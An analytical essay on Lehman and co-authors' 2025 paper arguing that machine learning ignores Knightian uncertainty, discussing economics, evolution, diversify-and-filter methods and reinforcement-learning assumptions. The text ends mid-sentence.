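# Joel Lehman and Co-authors on the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning

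## What Knightian uncertainty is and what the paper claims

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as probabilities. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from the measurable uncertainty of dice games and fire insurance, which he called risk. Economists have argued over the distinction ever since. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning's mathematical frameworks leave no room for events that nobody could list in advance, and that this omission helps to explain why AI systems are still fragile. They add that biological evolution, without any framework, has produced organisms that cope with such events.

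Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the paper's five authors, are known for novelty search, an algorithm that rewards a behaviour for being unlike earlier behaviours instead of for getting closer to a goal. In their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argued more broadly that people often reach ambitious goals by steps that did not look like progress at the time. The 2025 paper is a position paper with no experiments or theorems, so its case depends largely on whether its concepts are coherent.

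### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the criticism concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error. The agent (the program, or the robot it controls) repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward the agent collects on average.

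That average is over the training distribution, meaning the situations the agent meets in training, weighted by how often each one comes up. The experimenter decides what the distribution includes. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples the agent trained on. A neural network produces an answer for any input of the right format, but there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible answer for an out-of-distribution one.

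Lehman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat based on the size and thickness of their caps. Its network learns a boundary between edible and deadly mushrooms by training on familiar species. When the agent finds a new species whose measurements fall in the middle of the familiar ones, the network still classifies it, because the boundary runs through that region too. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone, however much it resembles good ones, because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

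### Knight and Keynes on risk and uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to calculate it from general principles, as one can with dice. The second is to count how often something happened in a large class of similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. The third is to estimate it when "no valid basis of any kind" exists for grouping the case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. He does his calculations and reaches a judgement, but his situation is so nearly unique that he has no record of similar cases from which to work out the chance that he is wrong. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

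Knight needed the distinction to explain profit. If a firm knows the odds, it can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, and competition removes any gain. Profit can therefore come only from outcomes whose odds nobody could know. Knight also thought the difference was one of degree. In his view, every real case falls somewhere between belonging to a perfectly uniform class and being wholly unique.

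John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year, and he distinguished risk from uncertainty as sharply as Knight did. His best-known statement of the distinction came later, in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937). There he used "uncertain" for matters about which "we simply do not know," such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. Roulette is not uncertain in this sense, he wrote, and even the weather is only moderately so.

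Lehman and colleagues fit Knight's distinction into a grid of what is known and unknown:

| | Knowns | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Deterministic situations | Risk |
| **Unknown** | Implicit knowledge | Knightian uncertainty |

"Known unknowns" are quantities we know are missing and can estimate. "Unknown knowns" are things a system has absorbed without representing them explicitly, and the authors set these aside. "Unknown unknowns" are new kinds of possibilities that are hard or impossible to anticipate, though they may look obvious afterwards. The authors think machine learning handles known knowns and known unknowns very well but struggles with unknown unknowns.

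They introduce that cell with a remark by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Nobody could ask how likely the wheel was until someone had thought of it, and by then it had been invented. The remark slightly overstates the point, because someone who had never pictured a wheel could still have wondered whether people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and could have put odds on it. But that vaguer question leaves out everything a person would need to know to prepare for wheels, such as that roads would be useful.

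### Ambiguity and unawareness

The phrase "Knightian uncertainty" covers two conditions, which Lehman and his co-authors do not distinguish. One is ambiguity, in which a person can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities. The other is unawareness, in which no one has thought of some of the outcomes.

The standard example of ambiguity is a choice between two urns that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Preferring the first urn when red wins implies that the chance of red in the second is below one half, and preferring it when black wins implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one. Even so, every possible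 outcome is imaginable, because the next ball will be either red or black.

Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gives a good example of unawareness. Someone 200 years ago asks whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They assign a probability to every science they know and every future science they can think of. Computer science is not on their list, and estimating the other probabilities more carefully would not add it.

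The argument about machine learning depends on unawareness. Under ambiguity, an engineer can still anticipate what might happen. If she does not know how slippery a floor will be, she can train a robot on the whole range of possible friction, or on the worst value in the range. She cannot do the same for a kind of event that no one has ever thought of. Lehman and colleagues mostly write as if they mean unawareness, and they refer repeatedly to a "qualitatively unknown future".

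The economists the paper relies on often defend a weaker idea than the paper's own. Knight's manufacturer, for example, knows that the new factory may or may not be profitable. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who insists that dogs, horses, elephants and human beings all face Knightian uncertainty. But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, uses the term for cases in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He calls cases in which people do not even know what kind of harm they face "ignorance", and sets them aside. His defence of Knightian uncertainty is therefore a defence of ambiguity, and it doesn't automatically extend to the paper's stronger idea. Sunstein also thinks the pure form is "pretty rare" in regulation, since officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

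In *Radical Uncertainty*, an essay on the book he wrote with King, Kay separates the coronavirus pandemic from things nobody could have imagined, such as the wheel. Experts expected a pandemic of some sort, although it made no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. Kay's distinction is finer than the grid of knowns and unknowns, which has no cell for the pandemic. It was not an unknown unknown, because people could name it, but they could not estimate its probability, so it was not a risk either.

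### Measuring robustness to what nobody can foresee

Lehman and colleagues define an agent's robustness to Knightian uncertainty as its capacity "to succeed or at least fail gracefully" in novel situations it could not have foreseen. This capacity is hard to test for, because whoever writes the test has foreseen the situation in it.

Part of the difficulty goes away because a test only has to surprise the agent and its designers, not the person who writes it. An outsider can write the test after training has ended, or one can deploy the agent and record what happens. Both methods measure how the agent handled the surprises that came. To conclude anything about the next surprise, one has to assume that it will resemble the earlier ones in some relevant way, and that assumption is weakest for unforeseeable events. A test also becomes less useful once designers have seen it, because they will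 train for it.

A smaller problem with "fail gracefully" is that the paper's definition doesn't penalize excessive caution, and it should. A robot that switches itself off whenever anything is unfamiliar fails gracefully every time, but it is useless.

Lehman and his co-authors acknowledge that formalising unknown unknowns is "near-paradoxical", and towards the end of the paper they ask how anyone could meaningfully measure a policy's robustness to things that nobody can fully anticipate. They answer that, in practice, some ways of acting are visibly more fragile than others when something unexpected happens. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly on a normal day, but one with fuel to spare has more options if something goes wrong, whatever it is. Kay makes the same point about engineering, where redundancy and modularity (building a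 system so that one part can fail without the rest) protect against faults that nobody predicted. He notes that banks regarded both as inefficient before the financial crisis and returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders.

This reply is partly right. We can prefer one aircraft to the other without an absolute scale of robustness. But extra fuel protects against particular problems that airlines already know about, such as closed runways and headwinds. It doesn't help an aircraft with a cracked wing, and it makes a fire worse. Someone who calls the aircraft with more fuel robust has already made a rough guess about which surprises tend to happen. The example shows that fragility comes in degrees and that general-purpose reserves are often worth having, but not that anyone can be robust to the unforeseen without a view of what the unforeseen is usually like.

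### The objection that every event has a probability

Many economists and statisticians think Knight's distinction is a mistake. Milton Friedman said that people behave "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", so there is no separate category of events without probabilities. This is the Bayesian view, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief, and any belief has some degree. The best-known argument for it is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey put forward between the wars. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. They have spent £1.20 and will get £1 back whatever the weather. A person can avoid such guaranteed losses only if their betting prices obey the rules of probability.

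A Bayesian can treat unawareness the same way, by listing every possibility they can think of and reserving some probability for "something else". If unforeseen events have upset one in twenty of their past forecasts, they can reserve about five per cent.

Sunstein replies that Friedman has changed the subject. An observer could watch how Sunstein's two Labradors react to cars and strangers and infer the probabilities on which they seem to act, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a person's choice to draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an undisclosed mixture gives no information about the mixture. Knight was asking about the objective odds, so the reply is fair to him. But it doesn't answer most Bayesians, who never said that their numbers were objective, only that an agent needs some numbers to act consistently.

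Kay attacks the betting argument itself. Sensible people do not bet on most things, and when they are asked about the unknowable they answer "I don't know". King and Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, add that putting a probability on every future event leads to "spurious precision". The refusal to bet is good advice in a casino, but an agent in the world cannot always refuse, since a forager who leaves the mushroom has also made a choice. Knight himself saw this. He described a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls and has no idea how many of each, and he granted that if the man had to bet, he would have to treat the chances as equal. (In 1987 two economists, LeRoy and Singell, went further and argued that Knight had agreed with the modern view all along. Kay rejects this as a rewriting of history.)

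A better reply starts from the word "conceivable" in Friedman's sentence. He took his view of probability from the statistician L. J. Savage, whose axioms are the standard foundation for it. According to Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his father meant the axioms to apply only in "small worlds", where a person can list everything that might happen along with its chances. An open world is not like that, and it is worth working out what an agent gains there from a catch-all. Let ε be the probability of "something else", and let pᵢ be the probability of the listed outcome oᵢ if the list turns out to be complete. The expected utility of an action a is then

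$$EU(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_i p_i\,U(a,o_i) + \varepsilon\,U(a,\text{something else})$$

The last term is awkward because it depends on how well the action turns out in a situation the agent cannot describe. If the agent has no idea, it has to enter the same value for every action. The term then cancels, so the catch-all makes the agent less confident but doesn't change how it ranks actions or what it does.

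The term ε matters only when the agent has reason to think that some actions prepare it better for surprises than others. Suppose spare fuel costs c per flight, and in a fraction q of surprises it prevents a loss L. Carrying it is worthwhile if εqL is greater than c. An airline can calculate this without naming a single surprise, which is a real success for the Bayesian. But it needs q, which can only come from experience of how surprises tend to go. Once a surprise arrives, ε is no longer useful, and the crew still has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, similarly complains that people want to know what to do if an official forecast is wrong and how they would recover, and that error bars don't help much with that.

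The Bayesian objection is sound as a theory of belief, but it gives little guidance on how to act. It also weakens the case against machine learning less than it first appears to. In the mushroom example, if death is a thousand times as bad as a meal is good, a forager should refuse whenever the chance of poison is above 1 in 1,001. Even a tiny catch-all will push the chance above that threshold, so a good Bayesian leaves the mushroom alone. But an RL agent in the usual setup has no catch-all. The experimenter supplies the training distribution, and the algorithm looks for the policy that does best on it, as if nothing else could happen. Lehman and colleagues can therefore accept Friedman's probabilities and still object to how people train machines.

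### The argument in steps

The paper's case comes down to five steps:

1. Open worlds keep producing situations that nobody could have foreseen, largely because billions of people keep inventing things and reacting to one another.
2. A general intelligence must be able to handle such situations, or at least to fail gracefully in them.
3. The formalisms of machine learning, and of RL above all, exclude such situations by assumption.
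4. Methods built on those formalisms are therefore unlikely to handle them well.
5. Biological evolution has no formalism, and its products often do handle them, so another way exists.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which does not follow strictly from step 3. A method can do more than the mathematics behind it guarantees, and Lehman and his co-authors grant that large language models are useful in many open-ended settings. They claim only that it "may be optimistic" to expect robustness as a by-product of methods that assume away the need for it. They also think that hard optimisation can make things worse, as in the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Lenders assumed that large numbers of risky loans would not default together, then optimised against that model as if it had captured the true risk. Step 5 is meant to answer a sceptic who accepts everything else but dismisses the problem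 because nothing could prepare for the unforeseeable.

Lehman and colleagues expect that researchers can find ways for machine learning to handle Knightian uncertainty, and they are not sceptics about machine intelligence. They also do not recommend evolutionary algorithms, which breed and mutate candidate solutions inside a computer. Most of these algorithms search for the best answer to a fixed problem, and their populations soon converge on one type of solution, so Lehman and colleagues think much the same criticism applies to evolutionary algorithms as to RL.

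## How evolution copes with the unforeseen, and whether machines could copy it

Lehman and colleagues use biology as an existence proof that robustness to surprises is possible. They credit evolution's success to four conditions that work together:

1. Lineages have to last. A lineage that cannot get through a change in its surroundings dies out, and there is no age at which it becomes safe.
2. Living things keep diversifying, partly because a new way of life is an escape from competitors and predators. The authors call each way of life a "bet" on what the future will be like.
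3. Species form part of one another's surroundings, so an adaptation in one species is a new situation for others. Trees with high branches, for example, created an opening for giraffes.
4. Nearly everything about an organism can change, including its brain and the way it learns.

Diversification supplies the candidates and, because species live among one another, also supplies many of the surprises that weed them out.

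Fear in mammals shows what this process can produce. A mouse is wary of open spaces in general, not just of the hawks it has met. Mammals react to a few simple visual features that may indicate a predator, and they tolerate false alarms because missing a predator can be fatal. A typical neural network runs the same computation on every input, whereas a frightened mammal reacts faster by using less of its brain. Nobody had to decide in advance that this was a good design, because predators ate the animals that reacted more slowly.

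The authors compare evolution to Karl Popper's account of science, in which a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it false. In this comparison, a genome is a hypothesis about how to persist, which extinction refutes but no length of survival can prove. Trilobites, a group of armoured sea animals, lasted for more than 200 million years, for example. The authors attribute their decline to predators such as early jawed fish, which swam and fed more efficiently. The last trilobites died out about 252 million years ago in the end-Permian mass extinction, which most geologists link to volcanic eruptions in Siberia.

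### Individuals, lineages and evolution as a whole

In this argument, "robust" can describe an individual, a lineage or evolution as a whole, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others. An individual is robust if it survives a surprise in its own lifetime, while a lineage is robust if some descendants survive, even when most individuals die. A lineage is more likely to survive if its mutations tend to produce usable variants. For instance, some people are born with six working fingers on each hand because human development can build an extra finger without a new design for one. Evolution as a whole is even more robust, and Lehman and his co-authors think that even a full-scale nuclear war would be unlikely to end it.

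Evolution as a whole is robust largely because its parts are expendable. Biologists estimate that more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. Someone who buys a self-driving car wants that particular car to cope with the unforeseen, so the existence proof has to rest mainly on individual organisms, whose record is mixed. Northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators, faced the same problem as the unfamiliar mushroom poses when people brought cane toads to Australia in 1935. The quolls had never met a toxic toad, and the toads looked like food, so the quolls ate them and died in large numbers.

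Other researchers draw a different lesson from biology. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) compares machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the standard twentieth-century theory in which evolution proceeds by small, gradual genetic changes. It argues that today's networks are unstructured and have far more parameters than they should need. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) adds that more recent evolutionary theory offers the framework AI is missing. If these researchers are right, copying the filter won't be enough, because without something like the developmental program that can build a sixth finger, most variants would be useless before any filter reached them.

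### What invasive species show

The paper's main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes, although none of its ancestors had lived in North America.

We hear about zebra mussels because they succeeded. A rule of thumb in ecology, the "tens rule", holds that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and that about one in ten of those spreads or becomes a pest. The figures are disputed. In 2005 the ecologists Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer looked at mammals, birds and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America, and found that about half succeeded at each step. Even one in ten may be too high, since many failed introductions leave no record.

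Lehman and colleagues could reply that they only need success to be possible. One in ten would also be a remarkable rate for robots dropped on another continent without retraining. That is fair, but the two cases are not very alike. A robot has a particular job to do, while a mussel succeeds if it leaves descendants by any means. Ballast water can carry huge numbers of larvae, and only a few have to survive, so the invasion is better evidence about lineages than about individuals. The Great Lakes were also similar to the mussel's usual habitat of cool fresh water full of plankton. And the native mussels, which were products of evolution too, failed to cope with the unforeseen arrival of the zebra mussel.

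### Filtering many models instead of training one

The authors contrast two ways of preparing for an open world. In *anticipate-and-train*, developers collect every situation they can foresee, train a single policy on them until it stops improving, and deploy it. In *diversify-and-filter*, they maintain many different solutions, discard those that fail as new problems turn up, and keep adding variants. The authors see evolution, science and market competition as examples of the second approach.

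In a Bluesky thread about the paper, Lehman suggested that a new edge case may be better used to filter many divergent models than to train one. When a model handles an edge case it was trained on, developers learn little about how it will handle the next one, whereas a model that succeeds without that training may have some more general ability. Similarly, a teacher who has coached a class on an exam question can no longer use it to find out who understands the subject.

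Here is an invented example. A developer has 100 policies that do equally well in training. Twenty of them would survive any new shock with probability 0.9, and the other 80 with probability 0.5, but the developer can't tell which are which. After *n* shocks, the expected share of the sturdier kind among the survivors is about

$$\frac{20\times 0.9^n}{20\times 0.9^n+80\times 0.5^n}$$

| Shocks so far | Policies left | Share of the sturdier kind | Chance that a survivor passes the next shock |
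|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 58% |
| 1 | 58 | 31% | 62% |
| 3 | 25 | 59% | 74% |
| 5 | 14 | 83% | 83% |

The method is appealing because the developer never had to describe a shock in advance or work out what makes a policy sturdy. But filtering would have found nothing if none of the 100 policies had been sturdy. It also shrinks the pool, and after twenty shocks only two or three policies would remain. Evolution avoids running out because the survivors reproduce with variations, and a machine version would need some equivalent.

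A developer can also do both, first using the edge case to filter and then training the survivors on it. Lehman's suggestion is best understood as advice not to skip the filtering.

### Whether surviving one shock predicts surviving the next

The example works only because each policy has a single survival probability that applies to every shock. Suppose instead that every policy has a 58% chance of surviving each shock, whatever happened before. Six or seven would be left after five shocks. They would look impressive but be no more likely to survive a sixth than the policies the developer threw away.

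Lehman and his co-authors appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea, popularised by the essayist Nassim Taleb, that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. But in 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen concluded from the fossil record that, within a given group, the chance of extinction hardly depends on how long a species or genus has existed. To explain this he proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their place, because everything around them is adapting too. Some later studies have found that older genera are safer, so the question is not settled. If Van Valen was right, though, past survival is a poor predictor of future survival because other species keep creating new situations, which is one of the authors' own four conditions.

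Popper is also an awkward source of support on this point. He held that a theory's success in past tests describes only its past performance and gives no reason to expect that it will pass new ones, so someone who accepts his view cannot also rely on the Lindy effect.

Diversify-and-filter brings back the reliance on the past that Lehman and his co-authors criticise, but in a weaker form. Anticipate-and-train relies on future *situations* resembling past ones, while diversify-and-filter relies only on the same *abilities* staying useful, such as noticing that something is wrong or keeping options open. This weaker assumption is more plausible in an open world, and any method of learning depends on some link between past and future. Whether the link holds for a particular kind of machine is an empirical question.

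Some relevant data come from SMERL, a method that Lehman and colleagues recommend as a starting point. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained five policies for a simulated robot in a single, unchanging environment and rewarded them for being different from one another. A second network looks at the state *s* of the robot and guesses which policy, *z*, is in control. Each policy then receives

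$$r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi)\ge R^*-\varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big)$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *q* is the probability that the second network gives to the right policy, *p* is the probability of guessing it blindly, and α sets how much distinctiveness is worth. The term in square brackets switches the bonus on only when the policy's total reward *R*(π) is within ε of the best known score, *R**. A policy therefore cannot earn the bonus by being different and useless. In a changed environment, the robot tries each policy once and keeps the best.

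The table gives the scores of the five policies when a force pushes on one of the robot's joints. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |
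| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Choosing the policy that does best at one force works badly, because the best policy at 300 comes fourth at 500, and the best at 500 and 700 comes last at 900, though every policy does badly by then. Dropping the worst policy works better, since policy 4 is last at 300, 500 and 700. These results come from one simulated robot, and the shocks differ only in strength. If rankings shift this much when the same push gets harder, they could shift more between shocks of different kinds. In tests of twelve policies for humanoid robots in *LocoManiLab* (2026), the policy that led under mild changes to the scene, lighting and cameras also lost its lead under stronger ones.

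### The cost of culling

The filter works through extinction, so copying it in machines means letting some policies fail. In the invented example, 42 of the 100 policies fail at the first shock and 86 have failed by the fifth. If each policy drives a car, those failures are crashes. A company can easily delete a failed policy, but the crash harms passengers and bystanders. SMERL has a smaller version of the same problem, because the robot has to try all five policies in the changed environment before it can select one. A car on an icy bend can't do that.

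Diversity among deployed machines can still help, even without culling. If all 100 cars run one policy chosen at random, the first shock has a 42% chance of defeating every car. If they run 100 different policies, 42 cars fail. The average number of failures is the same, but the mixed fleet avoids the risk of every car failing at once. The company then has to test and maintain 100 policies instead of one.

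The best way to avoid the harm of culling is to do it in simulation. Popper said that people can let their theories die in their place. But a simulator contains only what its designers put into it, so developers still seem to need to anticipate what the models will face. Lehman and colleagues mention a way around this for language models, which is to order the training data by date and let competing models face each period in turn. For example, developers could train many forecasting models on shopping records up to 2018 and cull those that perform poorly on records from 2020. The pandemic would be new to the models, and no one would come to harm. The developers would already know about the pandemic, though, and would have to avoid designing for it.

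Harsh culling also destroys variety that might have been useful later. In biology, a trait that evolved for one purpose sometimes becomes important for another, as when jaw bones in early mammals became parts of the middle ear, but only if the trait survives until then. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman co-authored, argues that judging AI research mainly by benchmark scores eliminates ideas whose value would have appeared later. It points out that neural networks themselves once looked worse than rival methods. Similarly, SMERL's policy 3 was the worst of the five in the undisturbed environment, so a filter on ordinary performance would have removed the policy that did best at forces of 500 and 700.

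### Artificial life, open-endedness and diverse policies

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms have fixed goals and converging populations, and they meet almost none of the four conditions. Their candidates usually aren't even part of one another's environment. The authors look instead to three other lines of work.

Artificial life is the study of simulated worlds in which creatures compete for resources, reproduce and evolve. Such a world could in principle meet all four conditions, but nobody has yet built one that keeps innovating for long. Recent projects populate these worlds with language models. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) have no set objective and build on texts they write for one another. *OpenLife* (2026) places agents in the open world and describes how they rewrote their own identities and adapted to a hostile environment. Both projects report lifelike behaviour, but neither compares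 its agents' robustness with that of conventionally trained agents.

Open-endedness research aims to produce continual novelty without simulating a whole living world. The best-known system is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). It generates obstacle courses for a two-legged walker while training walkers to solve them, and a walker trained on one course can move to another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. A 2025 thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that such training makes agents more resilient to unseen tasks and unfamiliar partners. Lehman and colleagues accept that it helps, but note that the new tasks have mostly come from one fixed class of environment, such as POET's obstacle courses.

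The paper's third proposal is the closest to Lehman's Bluesky suggestion. Developers would use a method like SMERL to find many solutions to ordinary situations, then repeatedly discard those that fail unusual test cases written by people or language models. On all three simulated robots tested, SMERL was at least as robust as standard RL to obstacles, pushes and motor failures, but every method failed most tests when the changes were large. Limits are to be expected, because SMERL's theoretical guarantee covers a changed environment only if the best behaviour there would also have been nearly the best in the original one. SMERL can find a slightly longer path when the usual one is blocked, but its training doesn't encourage behaviours that would have worked badly in the original environment.

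The closest thing to a recent test is an experiment with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mutate warriors. When they evolved each warrior against a single human-written opponent, the warriors together beat or tied 96.3% of 294 such opponents, but the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. They then ran many rounds, evolving a new warrior in each round against the winners of earlier ones. Later warriors did increasingly well against human-written programs they had not faced before. Removing the mechanism that preserved diversity made the search worse.

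This supports the idea that adapting to one another's innovations can produce general abilities. It is weaker evidence for diversify-and-filter, because each new warrior evolved to beat known opponents, much as in anticipate-and-train. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more alike over time, whereas the authors' account of evolution would suggest ever more variety. The rules of Core War never changed, so the only surprises were new opponents.

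### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these experiments compares diversify-and-filter with anticipate-and-train on unforeseen challenges using the same amount of computation, and no other published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to either. The comparison matters because anticipate-and-train is a stronger rival than the mushroom example suggests. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools. Training them with several kinds of disturbance closed about 27% of the performance gap on a kind of runtime error that had not come up in training. The agents had apparently learned to keep retrying, which is the sort of general ability that a filter is supposed to find.

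More variety in training does not always help, however. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), a little random variation in the simulator often improved performance in altered environments, sometimes outside the range of the variation. But widening the range could undo the gains. One explanation, given in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is that a policy trained for widely different conditions may act too cautiously in all of them.

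A fair test would give three groups the same total amount of computing. The first would train one policy on everything its developers could foresee. The second would train many diverse policies and cull them. The third would train the same diverse policies but discard the same number at random, to show whether any benefit came from the culling or just from variety. Outsiders would write the shocks after the developers had fixed their methods, and the shocks would differ in kind, not only in strength. The first group would train on early shocks as they arrived, while the second used them to cull. Only later shocks would count towards the result, and every group would get the same number of attempts at each. The score would include the failures of culled policies. It would also include ordinary performance, so that a robot could not win by always switching itself off.

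If diversify-and-filter must use the same total computing as a single policy, each of 100 policies gets a hundredth of the budget, so the assumption that they match the single policy in ordinary use may well be false. Developers could save money by making all 100 from one large pretrained model, but the copies would then probably share many of its blind spots, and a shock that made one fail would be likely to make the rest fail too.

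## What reinforcement learning assumes away, and attempts to put it back

Most work in RL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent usually tries to maximise the expected value of its return:

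$$G = R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots$$

Here *R*₁ is the next reward, *R*₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Lehman and colleagues object to several of reinforcement learning's assumptions, many of which researchers have already relaxed. In a bounded-parameter MDP, for example, a researcher doesn't need to know the exact transition probabilities but still has to supply bounds on them. Lehman and his co-authors think nearly every relaxation is flawed because a researcher must specify in advance, in numbers, how the world might vary.

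### Time

Developers usually train and deploy an agent in the same unchanging world. The mathematics doesn't require this. A state can include the date, the weather and what other people are doing, so an MDP can describe a changing world. The agent also doesn't have to know every state beforehand. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, point out that an established algorithm, RMAX, lets an agent discover states as it goes. They conclude that unknown states cause no major problems as long as the agent knows what actions it can take.

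However, RMAX has to try each action in a state many times to learn its effects, and it assumes that anything it hasn't learned about gives the maximum reward. This works well for exploring a video game, but it would be a terrible way to learn which wild mushrooms are edible, because one mistake can be fatal.

Discounting makes outcomes beyond some horizon count for very little. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 at step 1,000 counts as a loss of only about 0.04 today. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases that to about 905, but it slows learning because long-run returns are noisier. Some algorithms maximise average reward instead of discounting, but they often assume ergodicity, which rules out mistakes that the agent can never recover from.

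A short horizon is a defect, but it has little to do with unknown unknowns, because a far-sighted agent is no better at recognising an event that nobody has thought of. One can even read γ as an allowance for surprises, since γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that something ends the run. This allowance has the same weakness as the Bayesian's catch-all for "something else". The 1% stays the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to be careful.

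RL also usually divides experience into episodes, separate attempts at a task that each begin afresh. A robot might finish each episode slightly faster by straining its motors. The wear is negligible within one episode but adds up over the robot's life. The formula for *G* doesn't require episodes, and a developer can train without them or add a penalty for wear. But someone has to notice the wear first, which is again the authors' complaint.

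### Risk

Expected reward doesn't measure variance. Lehman and colleagues give the example of two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, one varying by about 5 minutes and the other by about 20. An agent that minimises average journey time is indifferent between them. But the fault is in the choice of reward, not in taking expectations. Suppose the passenger has to catch a train in 50 minutes, and the reward is 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it. If journey times follow a bell curve with standard deviations of 5 and 20 minutes, the expected reward is 0.98 for the more reliable taxi and 0.69 for the other.

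Safe RL also has methods that penalise variance or optimise for the worst case. Lehman and his co-authors reply that these methods measure risk only within the environments the experimenter supplied, and that the experimenter also chooses the reward and the measure of risk. They are right, but relying on the experimenter's choices is partly unavoidable. With a self-driving car, someone has to decide that a crash is worse than a late arrival, and the people who build and ride in the car are better placed to do so than a process of trial and error. The choice of environments is the serious problem, because no one can include a situation they haven't thought of.

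Training a single agent also hides the risk that a whole fleet running the same policy will fail at once. RL could represent that risk by treating the fleet as the agent, but developers rarely do this.

### Why long chains of steps fail

Lehman and colleagues also use correlation to explain why language-model agents struggle with long tasks. Small errors compound over a chain of model calls, which they mistakenly attribute to risk being correlated across the calls. If a task has 100 steps that each succeed independently 99% of the time, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, so that either every step worked or none did, the task would succeed 99% of the time.

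What matters is whether the agent can recover. The source they cite, *Faith and Fate* (2023), considers a chain in which each step turns a correct state into an incorrect one with probability ε, and an incorrect one back with probability at most *c*. If the chance of recovery is exactly *c*, the probability *s*ₙ of being correct after *n* steps is

$$s_n=(1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c$$

With ε = 0.01 and no recovery, *s*ₙ falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. If there is a 10% chance of recovery at each step, it levels off at 91%.

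Real errors are not independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total of numbers that they looked up one at a time. When the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, most models made more mistakes afterward. Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem, but prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix it. Such clustering makes recovery harder in tasks that allow some errors, but it doesn't make a first error more likely, so it can't explain why models fail long tasks that allow none.

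Correlation is a danger when several calls check one another. Elliot Meyerson, one of the five authors of the Knightian paper, later worked on a system that relies on such checks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and a lead of *k* votes decides, the vote is right with probability at least

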